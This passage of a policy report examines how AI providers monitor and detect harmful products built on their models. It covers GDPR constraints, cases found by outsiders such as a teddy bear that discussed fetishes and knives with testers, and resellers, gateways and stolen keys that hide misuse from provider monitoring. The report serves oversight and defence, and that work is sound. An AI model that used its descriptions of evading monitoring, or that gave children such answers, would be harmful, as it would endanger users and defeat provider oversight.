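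### Sensitive data under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. If the toy maker sells bears in Europe, it is normally the controller of the personal data in what the children say, and the model provider that generates the bears' answers is its processor.

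OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) takes this position, listing monitoring for abuse and safety among the things OpenAI does on the customer's behalf. This makes sense for an honest toy maker, which would presumably want to know if someone was misusing its bear, but much less sense for a scammer, who would never instruct a supplier to investigate the scam.

If a provider decides for itself to look for wrongdoing by its customers, it may be the controller for that work under the GDPR, and would then need its own legal basis. For ordinary personal data, it could argue that its legitimate interest in preventing misuse outweighs the intrusion. This argument is reasonable, and the GDPR mentions fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest.

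The law is stricter about sensitive data, such as biometric data used to identify someone or information about their health, religion or sexual orientation. A legitimate interest is not enough to process this data, so the provider needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law.

In their 2020 work on monitoring, Javadi and colleagues pointed out that a provider may have to process sensitive data to learn whether it is allowed to process it. If a child tells the bear that her brother has epilepsy, the provider's software has to analyse the message to find out that it contains health information, and that analysis is already processing. The problem is even more direct for face recognition, because the proposal to count the people a customer is tracking by grouping face encodings depends on analysing biometric data.

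In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the stricter rules for sensitive data harder to avoid. In a case about Meta's collection of data from other websites and apps, the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the stricter rules apply to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. The ruling wasn't about AI models, but a month of conversations with eight thousand children is very likely to contain at least one remark about someone's health.

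Consent is an awkward basis for monitoring. The provider can't identify the end users, so the integrator would have to ask for their consent. A careful toy maker could explain the monitoring to parents, but a scammer is very unlikely to tell victims that the provider checks their conversations for fraud. A public-interest exception would suit monitoring better because it doesn't depend on the cooperation of the company under suspicion. However, it requires a law that provides for it and includes safeguards for the people whose data the provider examines.

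With Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, fewer people can see the text and the provider keeps less of it, both of which the GDPR encourages. But automated analysis also counts as processing, even if no person reads the result, so a provider still needs a legal basis for running the monitor. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that systems like OpenAI's might help companies comply with the GDPR, depending on how they work and what regulators say.

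A provider could reduce the intrusion by starting with less revealing information, such as the number and timing of requests, and examining the text only when an account stood out. Most end users' text would then go unexamined, but the provider would miss products that stand out only by their content, such as the romance scam.

### What end users know

When a child talks to a toy bear built on a provider's model, her parents may never have heard of the provider. They rely on the toy maker's privacy notice to learn that other companies process her words. The GDPR lets the toy maker describe those companies by category, such as "suppliers of AI services", rather than by name, so a parent could read the notice carefully and still not learn whose model is in the bear.

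Parents could also misunderstand the term "customer-controlled." The customer is the toy maker, which controls the record of what their children said. If the toy maker switches to ZDR with Private Safety Processing, the provider keeps no conversations, but the toy maker may have up to 30 days of encrypted records that it did not have before. Convective warns companies that their own access rules have to cover these records. A toy maker that tested its bear for one afternoon may not be careful about who can open them.

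End users can also benefit from retention. A person who has lost money to a romance scam would probably want the provider to have kept the messages, since they might help prove what happened. With default logs, the provider might still have them if the victim came forward within 30 days. Under ZDR it would have none, and with Private Safety Processing any surviving records would be in the scammer's storage.

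OpenAI and Anthropic both describe long discussions with the companies that buy access, but neither mentions consulting end users about these systems. A bank or hospital in those discussions can speak to some extent for its own clients or patients, but no participant had much reason to speak for the users of products built to harm them.

An end user who wants to object or have a conversation deleted would usually have to start with the integrator. The provider may know her only as a hash attached to some requests and would need the integrator's help to find out which hash is hers.

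## Harmful products found by outsiders

A provider that keeps less text depends more on other people to tell it about harmful products. Journalists, security researchers and consumer groups have all reported such products without access to any provider's logs. In most of the best-known cases, the provider acted only after they contacted it or published what they found.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore-based company, sells a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma. In 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer organisation, bought Kumma and three other AI toys to see how they handled questions about subjects such as matches, knives, pills and sex. One toy could not hold an internet connection for long enough to test. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025) reports that two others usually deflected the questions, often by suggesting that the child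 ask a grown-up, but that Kumma's safeguards were less consistent.

Kumma's owners could choose its model on a web page, and the default was OpenAI's GPT-4o. With that model, Kumma explained sexual fetishes in detail. With a model from the French company Mistral, it told testers where to find knives, pills and matches and how to light a match, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. OpenAI could have seen only the GPT-4o conversations, so even perfect monitoring by OpenAI would have missed the advice about matches.

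PIRG had asked OpenAI for its position on children's products that use its models. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require integrators to keep minors safe, and said it monitored its services for violations. It also told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, a rule that is hard to reconcile with selling access to toy companies.

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The timing suggests OpenAI acted because of the report rather than its own monitoring. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and promised a company-wide safety audit. PIRG welcomed the response but called it "far from a systemic fix", as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker*.

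The audit took about a week, and FoloToy then put Kumma back on sale. When PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about fetishes. Outside testing seems to have improved this one product.

It is less clear whether OpenAI ever restored FoloToy's access. By late November, Kumma's web page offered two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, but neither company confirmed that the suspension was over. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that in March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, even though FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. The advertising may have been false, or FoloToy may have been using another account or an intermediary. OpenAI's statement is the best evidence that it did not formally lift the ban, but it doesn't establish which model the bear was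 using.

### More toys in 2026

PIRG next tested the providers themselves by applying for developer access from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Only Anthropic asked what it planned to build and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three platforms as OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's questions did not prevent the experiment. NBC News also found that Anthropic did not show its extra rules on products for minors to every type of applicant.

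The same PIRG investigation found more than 20 toys advertised as using OpenAI's models and five advertised as using Google's, despite Google's ban on services for children. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems, so some of the claims may be false. OpenAI had encountered this problem before, when it investigated the toy maker Alilo in December 2025 and said it had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain.

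Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews products for families, judged 27% of the AI toy responses it tested unsuitable for children. In November 2026 the BBC asked a plush toy sold for three-year-olds a question about sex. The toy replied as if to a child in a self-harm crisis, according to Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*. Nobody could find out who made the toy.

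A retailer can stop selling a toy without knowing which model is in it, but a provider can't suspend an integrator that nobody can identify. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew two toys that researchers had tested, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026). In early December Amazon went further, removing many AI toys and introducing safety checks for new ones (Ulanoff, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, 2026). A retailer can also act against every toy in a category, while a provider can act only against its own customers.

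### AkiraBot's spam

AkiraBot was a program that posted advertisements through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. It promoted a search-engine marketing service that cost about $30 a month. 404 Media's *Scammers used OpenAI to flood the web with SEO spam* calls the service a scam. The program sent text from each website to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which wrote an advertisement that mentioned the business. Because every message was different, spam filters could not catch them simply by looking for repeated wording.

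The security company SentinelOne found copies of the program along with its records. SentinelOne's *AkiraBot* reports that the program had successfully spammed more than 80,000 sites by January 2025, and that it targeted more than 420,000 across all the records. The oldest files dated from September 2024, and the program was still active when SentinelOne published its report about seven months later, in April 2025.

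SentinelOne shared its research with OpenAI, which disabled an API key and said it would keep investigating and disable any associated assets. The versions SentinelOne examined used two keys in total, but OpenAI mentioned only one in its statement.

OpenAI would have had trouble recognising AkiraBot from a single request. The system prompt accurately described an assistant that "generates marketing messages", and an honest advertising agency might use the same words. The abuse took place outside the API, when the program got around tests meant to keep bots out and posted the messages on websites whose owners hadn't asked for them.

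The pattern should have been easier to notice, because the customer was using at most two API keys to generate tens of thousands of similar messages, each addressed to a different business. That would have justified asking the customer how it was sending the messages, though it would not have proved abuse. OpenAI has not said whether its systems had already flagged the account.

### Dean.Bot and the voice-controlled rifle

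Some harmful products operate openly. In January 2024, a chatbot at Dean.Bot spoke to voters as Dean Phillips, a congressman who was running for the Democratic presidential nomination. We Deserve Better, a super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited money to support a candidate), had hired the start-up Delphi to build it. The bot told users it was an AI tool and not the real Phillips, according to NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024).

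OpenAI prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent, so the product broke its rules despite the disclaimer. OpenAI removed Delphi's account shortly before the New Hampshire primary. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* says the removal was in response to a *Washington Post* story about the super PAC. One of the super PAC's founders had been chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

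OpenAI said that the developer had knowingly broken its rules. Delphi's co-founder, Dara Ladjevardian, said that the company had "incorrectly" believed OpenAI's terms allowed the bot, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI Bans Developer Over Bot Mimicking Presidential Candidate*. The disclaimer and obvious web address support Ladjevardian's account more than they suggest concealment, though a company can knowingly break a rule in the open. A pre-launch review would probably have settled whether the terms allowed the bot.

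The voice-controlled rifle was even more visible because its builder published videos of it. According to Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI*, an engineer using the name STS 3D began posting about a motorised swivel chair in August 2024 and had turned the mechanism into a sentry gun by November. In a January 2025 video, the engineer gave spoken commands through OpenAI's Realtime API, an interface for live conversation, and the gun turned and fired. The videos showed only blanks and simulated lasers.

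OpenAI cut off the engineer within days of the video spreading online. *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* (Tangermann) reports that OpenAI said it had "proactively identified" the violation and told the developer to stop before journalists asked about the rifle. That doesn't show whether OpenAI first learned of the violation from the engineer's traffic or from the video, so this case is weaker evidence for outside detection than Kumma or AkiraBot.

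### ByteDance and an Israeli military unit

Reporters can also find uses of AI that the public never sees, if insiders help them. In December 2023 Alex Heath of *The Verge* obtained internal documents from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Suspends ByteDance's Account*, the documents showed that ByteDance had used OpenAI's API in almost every phase of developing its own language model, including training and evaluation. OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.

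The Verge's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's account* (2023) reports that OpenAI suspended the account while it investigated and called ByteDance's use of its API "minimal". ByteDance acknowledged using GPT-generated data to annotate its model, but said it had removed the data around mid-2023. It had bought most of its GPT access through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to TechNode's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's access to ChatGPT after it reportedly violates usage terms* (2023), which may explain why OpenAI called the use minimal while the documents described heavy reliance. Suspending the OpenAI account therefore affected only a small part of the activity.

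People also supplied the evidence in the Israeli case. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Calcalist, an Israeli financial newspaper, identified the customer as Unit 8200, an intelligence unit whose unofficial motto was reportedly "a million calls an hour".

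Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, its vice-chair told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Smith said that Microsoft had examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had never looked at the ministry's content. The records supported parts of the *Guardian* report, such as the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked *The Guardian* and said that its sources outside Microsoft had information the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

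Microsoft could therefore tell that the customer was storing a lot of data and using AI, but it needed outsiders to tell it what the data was. This was partly Microsoft's own choice, because Smith described not reading customers' content as a principle in such investigations. The case also concerned storage at least as much as AI, and Microsoft did not say what the AI services did. Even so, the case shows that a provider may learn little from business records alone.

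The decision may have come too late to interrupt the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the *Guardian* report, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the *Guardian*'s request for comment.

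### How quickly the providers acted

| Product or use | Who found it | Launch to action | Public report to action | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's language model, 2023 | The Verge | Not reported | Same day | OpenAI suspended the account during an investigation |
| Dean.Bot, 2024 | *The Washington Post* | Not reported | Probably days | OpenAI removed Delphi's account |
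| Voice-controlled rifle, 2025 | Viewers of a viral video, though OpenAI says it found the violation itself | Not reported, but the gun existed by November 2024 | Days after the video | OpenAI cut off the engineer |
| AkiraBot, 2025 | SentinelOne | About seven months | Before publication | OpenAI disabled an API key |
| Israeli military surveillance, 2025 | *The Guardian* | Not stated by Microsoft | 50 days | Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services |
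| Kumma, 2025 | PIRG | Not reported | One day | OpenAI suspended FoloToy |
| Unidentified plush toy, 2026 | BBC | No known action | No known action | Nobody could identify the toy's maker |

OpenAI usually acted within days once a product came to public attention, so it probably took longer to find out about these products than to act on them. The launch dates needed to confirm this are mostly missing. Microsoft took much longer, but it was investigating a government customer without reading the customer's data.

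Publicity may also have made the providers more willing to act. A story about a teddy bear and sexual fetishes embarrasses OpenAI more than a private email does. OpenAI did disable AkiraBot's key before SentinelOne published, although it presumably knew that a report was coming. The GPT Store offers better evidence that private reports can work, since most of the chatbots that Shen and colleagues reported to OpenAI soon disappeared.

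### What outsiders have that providers lack

For $99, PIRG could learn things about Kumma that OpenAI would have struggled to learn from its logs. The testers knew that they were talking to a teddy bear and which questions were supposed to come from a child. They could also see how FoloToy advertised the bear, switch between models, and keep talking after the first acceptable answer.

Outsiders can also see a scam as its victims do. Someone who joins a fake dating service sees its advertisements, the profile it shows them and then the request for money, which may come by phone or through another website. In its investigation of the spam program AkiraBot, SentinelOne could instead read the program's own list of the websites it had spammed.

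But outsiders see only a small sample. Murray and colleagues warn that the toys gave different answers to the same question at different times, so a test that finds nothing wrong doesn't show that a toy is safe. The results can also go out of date. Pendley (2026) warns in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that a bear bought in November may have changed by February. Kumma, for example, changed for the better within a month.

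Outsiders also struggle to find out which provider is involved. Curio, another company whose toy PIRG tested, mentioned OpenAI and Perplexity only in a list of companies that might receive a child's information. PIRG couldn't determine exactly which model the third working toy, Miko 3, used. Kumma's two kinds of bad behaviour came from different companies' models, so a parent who saw both would not have known whom to tell.

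The most effective investigation would combine what outsiders observe with what providers have in their logs. If the BBC gave providers the exact words of the plush toy's reply and the time it heard them, each provider could search its recent logs for a match and identify the account. This would work only if the provider still had the text. OpenAI keeps it for 30 days by default, and many journalists need longer than that to finish a story.

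### Why these cases cannot give a detection rate

These cases are poor evidence of how often the providers' monitoring fails, because people hear about a product like Kumma when it stays on sale long enough for someone to buy it. If OpenAI had suspended another toy maker during its first week of testing, that company's toy would probably never have been sold or reported on.

Suppose two providers each have 500 harmful products built on their models in a year. The first quietly stops 480 of them (96%), and the second stops 50 (10%). Journalists have time to investigate only a few products, and they publish five stories about each provider, so the public record is the same for both. Journalists might find cases more easily at the second provider, where 450 harmful products remain instead of 20, but the number of stories also depends on how many journalists are looking and what interests them.

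The cases also skew toward the kinds of products that attract press coverage. A talking bear is easy to buy, easy to film and alarming to parents. Dean.Bot involved a presidential candidate, and the rifle made a striking video. A small romance scam in a language that few technology reporters speak is less likely to be covered, and its victims may be too ashamed to talk about it. Providers' own investigators sometimes publish such cases, but they also choose which ones to announce.

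Credit for a discovery can also be wrong. A provider may already be investigating a product when a journalist calls, or may falsely claim afterwards that it was, to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI's account of the rifle could be accurate, but nobody outside the company can check it.

These cases show that serious misuse can get past a provider for months. AkiraBot is the clearest example, because SentinelOne had dated records of what the program did. To learn how often this happens, someone would need to test a random sample of products built on a provider's API and compare the results with what the provider had already found. Outsiders can't draw that sample because providers don't publish lists of their integrators. After PIRG tested the sign-up process, R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both of its reports, said that an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who had told it they wanted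 to make a product for children.

### Reporting a product

OpenAI has a public form for reporting content, Anthropic gives an email address for its safety staff, and Microsoft runs an abuse-reporting portal. Security companies often contact a provider's security team directly, as SentinelOne did. Journalists and campaigners tend to contact the press office, and may get a faster answer because a story is about to appear.

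These routes are much less useful to end users. A chatbot in OpenAI's own store can have a button for reporting it to OpenAI, but a toy bear has no such button. A parent would have to discover that the toy uses an outside model, work out whose it is and find the right form. The parent is more likely to complain to the shop or the toy maker, and neither has to pass it on to the provider.

The child is even less likely to report a problem. A six-year-old whose toy bear gives clear instructions for lighting a match may think it is working as it should. Rachel Franz of the child advocacy group Fairplay told NPR that it was "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm" from these toys (OPB, *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, 2025).

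Providers could make reporting easier by requiring integrators to name the model on the product's packaging or website and link to a reporting form. This would help with carelessly built products and with legitimate products that someone misuses. A scammer would leave the notice out, but its absence might then give investigators a reason to look more closely. Providers could also tell people what happened to their reports. PIRG had to ask OpenAI months later whether FoloToy's ban was still in force, and OpenAI did not explain in its answer why FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1.

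### Protection for people who test products

Someone who buys a toy and asks it questions is using it normally and runs little legal risk. A tester who opens an account under a false identity, or tries to bypass a safeguard to see whether it works, runs more risk because the company's terms may prohibit both.

A witness's written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) describe how companies' terms of use can restrict tests of chatbots that teenagers use. Meta's terms forbid users from overriding safety filters. Character.AI's forbid misrepresenting an affiliation and evading technical measures, both of which the witness considered necessary for testing with teenage personas. Google's policy prohibits "misleading activities", which is broad enough that it might cover an adult who pretends to be 14. These rules have legitimate purposes, since a real attacker would behave much like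 a researcher running these tests, but they also let a company close the account of a researcher whose findings it dislikes.

US law gives outside testers only partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who checks whether an AI toy bear will discuss sex with a child. It also doesn't stop a company from banning the tester or suing for breach of contract.

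A provider could reduce the risk to testers by promising in writing not to ban or sue those who test products in good faith, avoid real users' data and report what they find. The promise would bind only the provider, so a toy maker could still object to a test of its bear. It also would not protect people who leak documents, as someone apparently did at ByteDance. They may have broken a duty to their employer, and their protection depends on whistleblower laws, which vary by country.

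## Cloud platforms, resellers and stolen keys

To act on a report about a harmful product, a provider must be able to match the product to an account, which may not belong to the product's maker. The toy maker might buy access from a cloud platform, or from a gateway that connects many customers to many models. A criminal might be using an API key stolen from an honest company. The table shows who can identify and stop the customer in each case.

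| Route | Who knows the customer | Who stores text | Who runs abuse checks | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for some models | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google | Google Cloud, for Claude models that require retention | Not stated by Anthropic | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry, for models Azure sells | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
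| Gateway using its own key | Gateway | Provider, under the gateway's account, and perhaps the gateway | Provider, on mixed traffic, and perhaps the gateway | Gateway for one customer, provider for the whole gateway |
| Stolen key | Nobody, because the provider knows only the victim | Provider, under the victim's account | Provider | Provider or victim, by cancelling the key |

### Models sold through a cloud

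AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others through its Bedrock service. It runs them in accounts that the model providers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. If the toy maker used Claude this way, it would pay AWS and send the children's questions to AWS's computers. Anthropic would write the rules for the bear, but AWS would have to check whether the toy maker was following them.

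AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for breaches of AWS's own terms and those of the model providers. For these checks, AWS keeps classifier-flagged text for up to 30 days with most OpenAI models. With Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it normally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the flagged part. AWS does not share this text with OpenAI or Anthropic.

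AWS lists no similar storage for older Claude models, except for suspected child abuse images, so a romance scam that used an older model might be harder to detect.

If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the address on the account to ask how the customer is using Bedrock. It can suspend customers who break the rules or don't reply. Asking could clear up many false alarms, but a customer who never checks that inbox could lose access without having done anything wrong.

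Microsoft has a similar role for the models it sells through Foundry, its AI platform, including OpenAI's. Customers buy them under Microsoft's Azure terms. Microsoft's systems and staff analyse prompts and answers for harmful content and patterns of misuse, and Microsoft (2024) promised customers that OpenAI would not have access to their data. Customers must answer its notices about suspected abuse to avoid an interruption. Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review and acknowledges that its detection may be less accurate for them.

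Anthropic says that when customers use its newest models on Google Cloud, the text they must retain stays with Google. On another cloud service, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data as it would for a direct customer. Anthropic might therefore be able to read flagged conversations from one toy maker that gets Claude through Amazon but not from another.

Dividing the work between companies makes it harder to link a spammer's accounts when they are spread across Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic. AWS does not say whether it tells model providers which customers it has suspended. If it does not, Anthropic could go on serving a company that AWS has just suspended for fraud.

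A cloud platform does have some advantages in investigating misuse. It may host the toy maker's website and database as well as the model the toy uses, although its privacy promises may stop it from looking inside them. It may also sell models from several providers. A platform that sold both models behind the Kumma bear could have monitored both, whereas OpenAI could monitor only its own.

### Gateways that pool many customers

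OpenRouter, a well-known gateway, puts many providers' models behind one interface and routes each request to one of them (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*). An integrator can then switch models without rewriting its software.

How much the provider can see depends on whose key the gateway uses. If the toy maker supplies its own OpenAI key, OpenAI still sees the toy maker's account, but if the gateway uses its own key for everyone, all the traffic appears to come from one very large customer.

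Suppose a gateway sends 2 million requests a day for 4,000 customers, and one of them runs a service that writes fraudulent emails. That service sends 1,000 of the daily requests, and classifiers flag 400 of those. If the service had its own account, its flag rate would be 40% and it would probably attract attention quickly. In the gateway's account, the 400 flagged requests make up 0.02% of the traffic.

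OpenAI could still find the fraud by grouping requests with the same system prompt, but it would need the gateway to identify the customer using that prompt. If the gateway refused, OpenAI could try to block similar requests, or it could suspend the gateway, which would also cut off 3,999 other customers. OpenAI requires such services to get approval in advance, which gives it a chance to agree on a procedure for such cases.

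A gateway can also rewrite instructions, choose a different model or edit the answer. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that gateways can do this because they decrypt each request before forwarding it. Often the reason is harmless, such as converting a request to another format. But it means that the system prompt OpenAI receives may not be the one the toy maker wrote. If the request passes through several intermediaries, the toy maker may notice a problem but be unable to tell which one caused it.

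Pooling can also weaken the separation between customers. Providers often cache the processed beginning of a prompt so that they don't have to process it again. *KeyPooling* (2026) investigates where intermediaries merge customers' identities in a way that lets one customer reach another's cache, and when that could expose the text itself. Even if a provider keeps accounts separate, two companies that share one account may have little protection from each other.

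Some intermediaries don't tell their customers that they are intermediaries. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's allegation that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, silently forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as their own. Those customers could not have told Anthropic what they were building because they didn't know they were using Claude.

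### The market for unofficial access

Other resellers have no permission from the provider. They attract people who want a discount or live where the provider does not sell access. They may get the access they resell from stolen keys, promotional credits or free accounts.

Hou and colleagues studied software that repackages free access to AI products as an API. They found 513 open-source projects that drew on 64 services, and 93% of the projects dated from 2026. Fifty of the 62 services whose terms they could examine restricted redistribution. About 19% of the routes through this software could choose or rotate between accounts, which can make one operator look like several small users.

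Hou and colleagues mention a project that let coding tools use a restaurant chain's customer-service chatbot as a free language model. The chain was an honest integrator whose chatbot had gained a second set of users. The study counts software projects but does not measure how many people use them or how often they cause harm beyond the cost of the free service.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines commercial resellers that it calls shadow APIs. These services sell access using their own credentials, get around regional restrictions and do not disclose where their answers come from. The researchers began with the published code of papers from two AI conferences and followed the web addresses in it to other projects. They found 17 resellers used in 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the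 time the study appeared.

Zhang and colleagues bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers between September and December 2025. They checked whether each model was the one advertised by sending it a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed this test. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In a separate trial with known models, fingerprinting was correct 96% of the time, so errors in the method are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

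Passing the test did not guarantee normal behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through the resellers, even though its fingerprint matched at all three. The researchers suspect the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Price did not predict how far accuracy fell.

Wu and colleagues ran a newer test on 20 intermediaries selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the provider and ten charged the same or more. For each model, the researchers asked each of 25 questions five times and compared the answers with the provider's own. Seven of the ten cheaper services gave noticeably different answers on at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time in a sample this small.

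The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Six services stood out both times, but 7 of the 35 combinations they retested gained or lost a flag, so one test doesn't reliably predict what a buyer will get next month. The test could also miss partial substitution. When Wu and colleagues replaced 25% of Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, they detected it only 4% of the time. A flag doesn't prove substitution either, because altered instructions or settings could change the answers.

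For identical requests, five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider did. At one service, the researchers could confirm from their account balance that they had paid for the extra tokens. The service may have added hidden text to each request or miscounted. If it added text, a provider trying to recognise a product from its instructions would also be reading text the integrator never wrote.

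Neither study used a random sample. Zhang and colleagues looked at resellers popular with researchers, while Wu and colleagues included only resellers that had an English website and accepted cards or PayPal, which leaves out much of the market. The studies are good evidence that buyers often get something different from the official service, but they can't show how often this happens across all resellers.

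Substitution makes outside reports harder to use. Suppose the toy maker buys "GPT-6 Astra" from a reseller and prints the name on the box, but the reseller supplies an open model. A parent who hears the bear say something alarming would complain to OpenAI, which would find nothing in its logs because it never received the conversation. The toy maker might not know about the substitution either, especially if it had tested the bear on the real model.

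### Why a stolen key looks like an honest customer

The toy maker may have passed an identity check, paid its bills for two years and never broken a rule. A thief who steals its key benefits from that record. Anthropic says the theft also helps the thief in three ways: the key can be resold, it provides computing at someone else's expense, and it makes the owner look responsible for what the thief does.

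Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes several cases involving stolen keys. Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, mixing the attacks with the owners' normal traffic. Another group tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over its keys for several providers, then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days.

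Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from customers and did not break into Anthropic's own systems. Customers often expose keys by accident in public code or downloadable phone apps. If the toy maker had put its key in the bear's companion app to avoid running a server, every buyer would have received the key with the app.

The trade in discounted access is also a source of stolen logins. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent its customers' requests to another model. The group also gave customers software that stole their real Anthropic logins, which it then sold to other resellers. A small company trying to save money could therefore have its own account stolen and used to run someone else's harmful product.

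Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that members of a network the company calls Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials, got around the safeguards on AI services and sold the stolen access to others. Some developed the tools, some adapted and supplied them, and others used them to make sexual images of celebrities without consent. The company's court filing, *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and that some had tools for several other companies' AI services.

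In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia against ten unidentified people, with claims that included computer fraud, racketeering and breach of copyright law. A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the network relied on. In February 2025, the company named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement.

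A reseller with a supply of stolen keys can carry on after one is cancelled, but a lawsuit can lead to the seizure of its website, which also cuts it off from its buyers. Microsoft called its lawsuit a powerful deterrent and published messages in which suspected members blamed one another. The messages show that the lawsuit frightened some people, but Microsoft gave no figures on whether misuse fell. Few providers would go to this expense for one fraudulent app, and a judgment may be hard to enforce against someone in Iran.

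The problem persisted in November 2026, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the centre attributed the attacks' low cost largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The centre also warned that attackers could now find a forgotten key in minutes. The publication doesn't separate attacks that used resold access from those that used open models. The distinction matters because a provider can cut off a reseller but can't stop someone from running an open model on their own computer.

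### Changes that can reveal a theft

A thief usually wants a stolen key for something other than what its owner built, so the provider may see a new system prompt, an unfamiliar network address, a model the customer has never used or a burst of activity at an odd hour.

Theft can be hard to detect from total volume if the thief sends few requests. Suppose the bear normally produces 20,000 requests a day and a thief adds 600. The total rises by 3%, which could easily happen on a rainy Saturday. But if the provider groups requests by system prompt and address, it can separate the bear's usual traffic from the 600 unrelated requests coming from a new location.

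The toy maker could have an innocent explanation, such as a new product or a contractor working from home. The provider can usually find out by asking, since the victim of a theft has no reason to lie. The toy maker can also compare its server's records with its bill. If the server sent 20,000 requests and the provider charged for 20,600, someone else sent the other 600.

Key theft is harder to spot in a gateway's account because new prompts and subjects arrive every day. The provider sees only the customers' combined traffic, so the gateway would have to compare each customer's current use with their past use.

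### Ways to restore the provider's view

One remedy is for each intermediary to attach a code to every request that identifies the customer behind it. OpenAI's safety identifier already does this for end users, but a gateway would need to send two codes, one for the toy maker and one for the child. OpenAI could then block the toy maker without affecting the gateway's other customers, and could recognize it if it caused trouble again.

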